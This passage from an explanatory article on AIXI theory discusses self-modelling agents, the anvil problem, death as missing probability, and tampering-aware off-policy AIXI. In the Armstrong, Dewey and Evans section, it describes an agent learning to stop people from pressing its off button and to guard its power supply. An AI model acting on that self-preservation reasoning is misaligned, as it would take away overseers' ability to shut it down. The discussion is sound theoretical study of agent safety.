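Reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares described the same year, uses hypotheses that can consult a reflective oracle and so can describe worlds containing other reflective AIXIs. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program could in principle approximate the agent more closely the longer it ran, although the agent itself still has unlimited computing power.

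But reflective AIXI keeps the input tape, and it may be more vulnerable to Christiano's argument than ordinary AIXI, which had some protection because no hypothesis could contain it. With a reflective oracle, a physics-only program can contain the agent and compute its choices, except where the agent picks at random between equally good actions. Model 2 then loses almost nothing per action, and its strange variants survive with it, so being able to represent itself does not give the agent a reason to think its actions matter.

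Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a more explicit model of itself. It keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. In each cycle it compares the available actions, assuming it will then behave as its self-model predicts. It looks only one step ahead, but as it learns that it keeps choosing better actions than its self-model predicted, the self-model comes to predict these improvements.

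Actions update only the agent's self-model, and percepts update only its environment model, so the agent never treats an action as evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter show that the environment model of such an agent equals AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. Christiano's argument therefore applies to this agent much as before. In the example with actions *a* and *b*, Self-AIXI would be as indifferent as AIXI.

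Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI, under an assumption they expected to hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this expectation with a counterexample that combines a computable environment with an unlucky choice of programming language, so that the agent never reaches the best policy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repair the result without this assumption by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. If its hypotheses contain the truth, its performance eventually stays close to the best possible, with the gap depending on how often it acts at random.

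Random exploration also bears on existential despair, because no model of physics can predict a truly random choice. If an agent with two actions lets a fair coin decide 2 percent of the time, even a physics-only model that knows the agent's preferred action can give that action a probability of only 0.99. The model then loses about 0.081 bits per action on average, so a 10,000-bit lead is gone after roughly 124,000 actions. This works only if the coin is truly random, since a computer that generates its "random" numbers by a formula is as predictable as before.

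Kim and Lee also describe AIQI, an agent with no environment programs. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Christiano's two models have no exact counterparts in AIQI, but a similar problem could arise because one possible predictor ignores the action and calculates the coming reward from the history alone. AIQI also explores at random, which gives it evidence against such a predictor wherever actions affect the reward.

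### One set of beliefs about everything

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint AIXI, which has a single set of beliefs that it updates on both actions and percepts, with hypotheses about the whole universe that can contain the agent. Meulemans and colleagues give one construction that uses reflective oracles and another that uses a new reflective universal inductor. The inductor answers queries about the agent's own predictive mixture, which averages over programs that can themselves consult the inductor. It leaves out the probability of programs that never produce an output, whereas a reflective oracle assigns that probability arbitrarily. But with the inductor, all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

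The agent's true universe is now among its hypotheses, so its predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the truth. With the usual weighting, the total prediction loss over all time is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for that universe. A physics-only hypothesis is correct here, and the agent can accept it and still prefer one action to another.

But that preference may rest on a very small part of the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is 99.9 percent sure that it lives in a universe where it takes *a* and gets 0.5, and gives the remaining 0.1 percent to universes where it takes *b* and gets nothing. When it considers *b*, it must rule out the favoured universe, so its prediction depends entirely on the 0.1 percent. It takes *a*, which fits its beliefs, and never finds out that *b* would have brought a reward of 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic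 policy, in any environment, can trap the agent in this way, because some set of beliefs makes that policy look best to it. The agent may believe that departing from its habits is itself strong evidence of a low-reward universe.

As in Christiano's argument, hypotheses with a tiny share of the agent's belief determine what it expects from actions it hasn't taken. Some of these hypotheses may be absurd, but others describe universes where a small glitch makes the agent take *b* and everything else works normally. Which ones dominate depends on program lengths that nobody can compute. Random exploration would help the agent escape the trap, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that it could also incapacitate the agent. They add that incapacitation is compatible with the theorems about long-run optimal behaviour, since every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

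## What would AIXI expect to happen if its hardware were destroyed?

An agent that experiments in the real world may break the computer it runs on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, raised this problem for AIXI in a comment on his 14 March 2008 blog post. A reader had suggested that AIXItl would be a working AI if given enough computing time. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI and AIXItl would both eventually drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". He argued that some hypothesis would predict a reward for doing so, and that neither agent could conceive of an outside event changing its computations. This became known as the anvil problem.

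Yudkowsky also objected that AIXI's mathematics assumes the agent can always recover what it loses. A reader answered that only the theorems about AIXI's performance need this assumption, and that AIXItl can still be run in a world where some losses are permanent. The agent would still choose by comparing expected rewards, so the anvil problem depends on what reward it expects after the anvil falls.

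### Acting without a body

In a LessWrong exchange with Tim Freeman, Wei Dai explained the mechanism by supposing that a short program *P* computes the universe. He presumed that the simplest environment program for AIXI is *P* plus code that puts AIXI's actions on its output port and reads its percepts from its input port. Christiano later called this Model 1.

Suppose AIXI considers an action that would crush its processor but leave both ports intact. In this program, actions come from the input tape, not the processor, so the program keeps putting them on the output port after the processor is gone. AIXI therefore expects to keep acting and receiving percepts.

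Dai's argument doesn't cover an anvil that also crushes the ports. The code that reads the percepts has always had a port to read, so programs that fit the agent's history can differ in what this code does without one. The code might report the state of whatever is now in the port's place, or it might search forever and output nothing. As with Christiano's strange models, AIXI's expectation would depend on which of these programs are shortest.

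Freeman, however, thought that once AIXI had seen enough of its own workings, or of similar machines, it would expect its outputs to have no consequences after its destruction. The simplest explanation would then be that physics produces its outputs, and any exception to physics would be needless complexity. Dai replied that a program with no code for inserting AIXI's outputs gives every action the same expected reward, so it doesn't affect which action AIXI chooses.

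Freeman's explanation is Model 2, so the exchange already contained both models and the reason Model 2 does not affect the decision. Christiano added the indestructible box, the comparison of program lengths, and the variants of Model 2 that respond to the agent's outputs. Freeman had expected the physics-only model to make AIXI more sensible, but Christiano argued that if AIXI accepted it, these variants would determine AIXI's actions.

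### Why despair doesn't make the agent careful

Model 2 correctly predicts that if the simulated computer drops an anvil on itself, its processor will stop and its output wire will stop carrying signals. An agent that believed Model 2 would therefore seem to know enough to be careful.

But this knowledge cannot affect the choice, because Model 2 predicts the same total future reward, 5, whether or not the agent drops the anvil. Suppose the agent gives Model 2 a weight of 0.999 and Model 1 a weight of 0.001. Model 1 predicts a reward of 5 if the agent leaves the anvil alone and 6 if it drops the anvil, because in Model 1 the agent survives and collects a small bonus. The expected reward is 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 6 = 5.001 for dropping the anvil and 5 for leaving it alone, so the agent drops it.

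A variant of Model 2 that happens to predict a penalty for dropping anvils would discourage the agent from dropping them, but another variant might predict a bonus.

### Could rewards or better sensors teach it?

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) treats the anvil problem as a symptom of naturalized induction, the more general problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself. The essay is a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI who proposes one repair after another.

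Xia first suggests letting AIXItl sense its own memory through a scanner that passes over its transistors and reports a 1 or a 0 for each. The agent could then learn how its hardware is arranged and how its physical state relates to its behaviour. Bensinger answers that the agent would predict the scanner's reports correctly but still be wrong about itself, because AIXI's definition fixes how its future actions follow from its memories, and no percept can alter that. No matter how well it knew its storage cells, it would not expect damage to them to corrupt its memories.

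A second proposal is to train the agent with something like pain. A human lowers its reward as it approaches a cliff or lifts the anvil, and since AIXI generalizes well, a few such lessons should teach it to avoid new dangers too. Bensinger has several replies:

- Some dangers give no warning, and some jobs require going near them. An agent that rescues climbers can't simply stay away from cliffs.
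- The agent learns to predict what its trainers will punish. If a danger is too unusual for them to recognize, it may correctly predict that no punishment will come.
- It may notice that punishments stop when nobody is near the button, and then test the cliff edge unsupervised.
- Small punishments near the edge do not rule out a large reward at the bottom. To deter the agent from checking, the punishment it expects might have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn.

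Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a punishment that large must be a reward of 0 in every remaining cycle. The trainers would have to convince the agent of this punishment without ever demonstrating it, since after a full demonstration the agent would have no cycles left to use the lesson.

Comparing AIXI with humans, one commenter remarked that his children would have killed or maimed themselves long ago without supervision. Bensinger agreed that a good architecture isn't enough without experience, and asked whether AIXI would ever outgrow its mistake. A child's mistake may come from a lack of data, but he believes AIXI's comes from its prior, the weights it starts with, so more data would not necessarily correct it.

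### Programs that stop

As Wyeth pointed out under Bensinger's dialogue, AIXI's programs that stop producing percepts already represent the end of its experience. AIXI therefore doesn't need Xia's best proposal, which is to include death among the hypotheses, either as a special symbol that nothing else can follow or as a program that halts.

The hypothesis that its inputs will go silent is useful to AIXI only if AIXI gives it enough weight at the right moment. Bensinger argues that a program predicting an ordinary life followed by silence will always be longer than some program predicting the same life continuing. Xia objects that AIXI does sometimes expect things to run out, since after seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 it should consider 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Bensinger replies that an agent's experiences before it jumps off a cliff look nothing like a countdown, and that every run of zeros it has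 seen has eventually ended.

A commenter called Cyan thought this had the complexity backwards. AIXI learns from experience that smashed machines stop working. A program that exempts one machine from this pattern must treat that part of the universe as special, which should make the program longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every program to which AIXI gives substantial weight already treats that part as special, because it has to get AIXI's percepts from there.

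Both have a point. The code for reading percepts needs no exception to physics, so a program can simulate the anvil correctly and read whatever signals remain. But if the input port survives, Model 1 can also keep inserting the agent's actions without extra code, because it already overrides physics at the output port. The simplest program that predicts lasting harm from the anvil would need a rule for when to stop inserting them. One commenter described such a program, which reads AIXI's next action from the tape and then lets the simulated computer produce all later ones. It correctly predicts that damaging the computer now would lower later rewards. But it contains Model 1's code plus the rule for switching, so it has less weight than Model 1 and affects AIXI's choice only if the loss it predicts is large enough to offset its lower weight.

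Bensinger proposes that each hypothesis instead combine a description of a lawful universe with a "bridge" that links parts of that universe to the agent's experiences. The agent could then revise the bridge, compare itself with other machines and consider worlds in which it no longer exists. Bensinger admits he hasn't shown mathematically that this would work better than AIXI.

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is one attempt at a formal theory of this kind. Its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside and include beliefs about the results of computations. A mathematical rule then determines which computations the universe is running. The agent's goals concern those computations, including its own, so it can care about a universe in which its program stops. Unusually, the theory doesn't allow goals that treat running an additional computation as bad in itself.

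### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the probability that AIXI's semimeasures leave unassigned as the chance of death. For a hypothesis ν, a history *h* and an action *a*, this chance is

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum covers every possible next percept *e*. An agent here is a rule that chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept comes, it never acts again.

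Martin and colleagues consider a second way to represent death, as a state that the agent can never leave and in which every reward is 0. Using a definition of value that counts rewards collected before death, they prove that the two representations are equivalent for an agent that maximizes expected reward. In any environment with missing probability, assigning that probability to the death state leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The agent therefore treats death as worth 0, although nobody explicitly gave it that value.

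Because death has a fixed value of 0, the scale of the other rewards matters. For example, an agent that knows its environment and has ten steps left might be able to either carry on or take an action that kills it at once. Carrying on is worth more than death if the reward is +0.5 per step, but less if it is −0.5, which a programmer could produce by subtracting 1 from every reward.

| Choice | +0.5 per step | −0.5 per step | −0.5 per step, with death set to −1 per step |
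|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on for ten steps | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Die now | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The agent stays alive in the first case and kills itself in the second. Subtracting 1 from the reward at each step would not change its choice between two options that it would survive, because both totals would fall by 10. The last column shows the fix, which is to add an explicit death state and lower its reward along with the others.

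Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of agent, which knows the true environment from the start, avoids certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative and some other option has value. If all its rewards are negative, it chooses certain immediate death whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would then have a reason to destroy itself once it became able to, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

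AIXI has to learn about its environment from experience, and surviving biases it towards thinking that its environment is safe. Suppose it gives equal weight to a risky world, with a 1 percent chance of death at every step, and a safe world that is otherwise identical. Only its own death could be evidence for the risky world, and it cannot learn from that. Each step it survives multiplies the risky world's relative weight by 0.99. After 100 steps, the probability it assigns to the risky world has fallen from 50 to about 27 percent, and it estimates a 0.27 percent chance of dying at the next step. After 459 steps, that estimate is about 0.01 percent, although the true chance in the risky world is still 1 percent.

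Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI never gives the true, risky environment more weight over time relative to its safe counterpart, and that its estimate of the risk approaches zero along its own history. The second result applies to histories that never end. With a constant 1 percent risk at each step, almost no agent survives forever, but its belief shifts toward the safe environment at every step it does survive.

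The estimate can remain high for actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always takes a safe action instead of jumping off a cliff gets no evidence about jumping and may continue to believe that it is fatal. This example assumes that AIXI never jumps, which the anvil problem puts in doubt. The theory shows how AIXI would behave given certain beliefs about when its percepts will end, but it doesn't show that AIXI would expect an anvil to end them.

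### Could AIXI learn caution anyway?

The anvil argument doesn't prove that AIXI would destroy itself. Wyeth has pointed out that nobody has made it rigorous, and that an approximation of AIXI would form many accurate beliefs about its hardware. In a comment on Bensinger's dialogue, Wyeth reports Hutter's view that the problem would not matter in practice, because the agent would watch itself act through its camera, much as a person sees their hand while writing, and could model nearly all its hardware from that. Hutter has also argued that many people believed in an immaterial soul and mostly stayed alive. A critic replied that pain protects people, and that those who can't feel it often injure themselves severely.

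Stuart Armstrong, with Daniel Dewey and Owain Evans, examined which parts of itself AIXI might learn to protect. They imagined an agent whose goal is to have as many objects called Grues as possible. Outputting 1 creates a Grue and outputting 0 destroys one. The agent can also see a clock and a button that switches it off for one step.

When someone presses the off button, the agent sees the clock jump from *n* to *n* + 2. If Grues decay or thieves take them while it is off, it learns that pressing the button leads to losses and tries to stop people from pressing it. It may then start to protect its power supply, especially if power cuts and knocks have had similar effects. A commenter objected that AIXI maximizes only its reward signal, not Grues. The argument still works if the losses lower the rewards the agent receives after it wakes up.

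This suggests how AIXI might avoid anvils without any concept of death. If longer interruptions have reduced its reward more, and it expects an anvil to cause a very long one, it has a reason to stay away even if it expects to wake up eventually. But it can learn only from interruptions it survives, and nothing guarantees that it will extrapolate from a brief power cut to a crushed processor.

Armstrong found that AIXI would not guard against every kind of tampering. Suppose another button reverses its decisions, so that it outputs 0 where it would have output 1. AIXI's record shows that every 0 destroyed a Grue and every 1 created one. Nothing in this record seems wrong, because AIXI doesn't try to explain its own past outputs, so it has no reason to guard the button. It would not learn to avoid the complete erasure of its memory, since the erasure would also remove the experience it would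 have learned from. It might notice false memories if they contradicted the rest of its evidence.

Wyeth's off-policy AIXI is a response to cases like the reversing button. If a history contains actions ordinary AIXI would not have chosen, it treats them as though someone less competent had been acting before it took over. Off-policy AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It works through its percepts from the beginning, recalculates what it would have done at each step, and uses the results as its past actions.

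Suppose engineers attach an electrode to the agent's hardware. The agent chooses to move its arm right in all 100 trials, but the arm moves left in the ten trials when the electrode is on. Ordinary AIXI's record shows ten leftward actions, which match the ten leftward movements on camera, so it finds nothing to explain. Off-policy AIXI calculates that it chose right every time, so it needs a hypothesis in which the electrode changes what the arm does. It can therefore learn about tampering with its hardware as it learns other facts about the world.

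Wyeth's theorem makes this precise. Let *f* be a rule for tampering that may replace the agent's intended action with another one, and let μ<sub>*f*</sub> be the environment μ with this tampering built in. Then

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t},\,e_{1:t})=\mu_f^{\,\pi}(a^*_{1:t},\,e_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability that off-policy AIXI receives the percepts *e* in μ while someone tampers with its actions, whatever actions *a*′ result. The right side is the probability that ordinary AIXI receives the same percepts in μ<sub>*f*</sub> when it takes its chosen actions *a*\* and nobody tampers with them. The two sides are equal because off-policy AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts, so the tampering acts on the same intended actions in both cases. The two agents therefore have the same expected reward.

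The theorem shows that off-policy AIXI copes with tampering exactly as well as ordinary AIXI copes with an environment that has the tampering built in. It does not show that the agent avoids anvils, because a version of it holds for every deterministic policy, including very bad ones. Wyeth argues informally that the agent would be cautious. Engineers would let the agent learn physics, and would harmlessly tamper with it, before giving it powerful limbs. The agent should then infer that an anvil might permanently corrupt its actions, perhaps leaving it with a reward of 0 forever, and so avoid the anvil.

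The theorem also covers only tampering with the agent's outputs. It assumes that the agent remembers its percepts correctly and can recalculate its choices without error, but on a real machine the same vulnerable hardware does both. Wyeth also raises the problem that a real agent can only approximate AIXI. If it gets a faster computer, it may recalculate its past choices and find better ones. It could then mistake its old errors for tampering and conclude that more computing power prevents tampering. Wyeth considers this possible for some approximations but has not been able to prove it.
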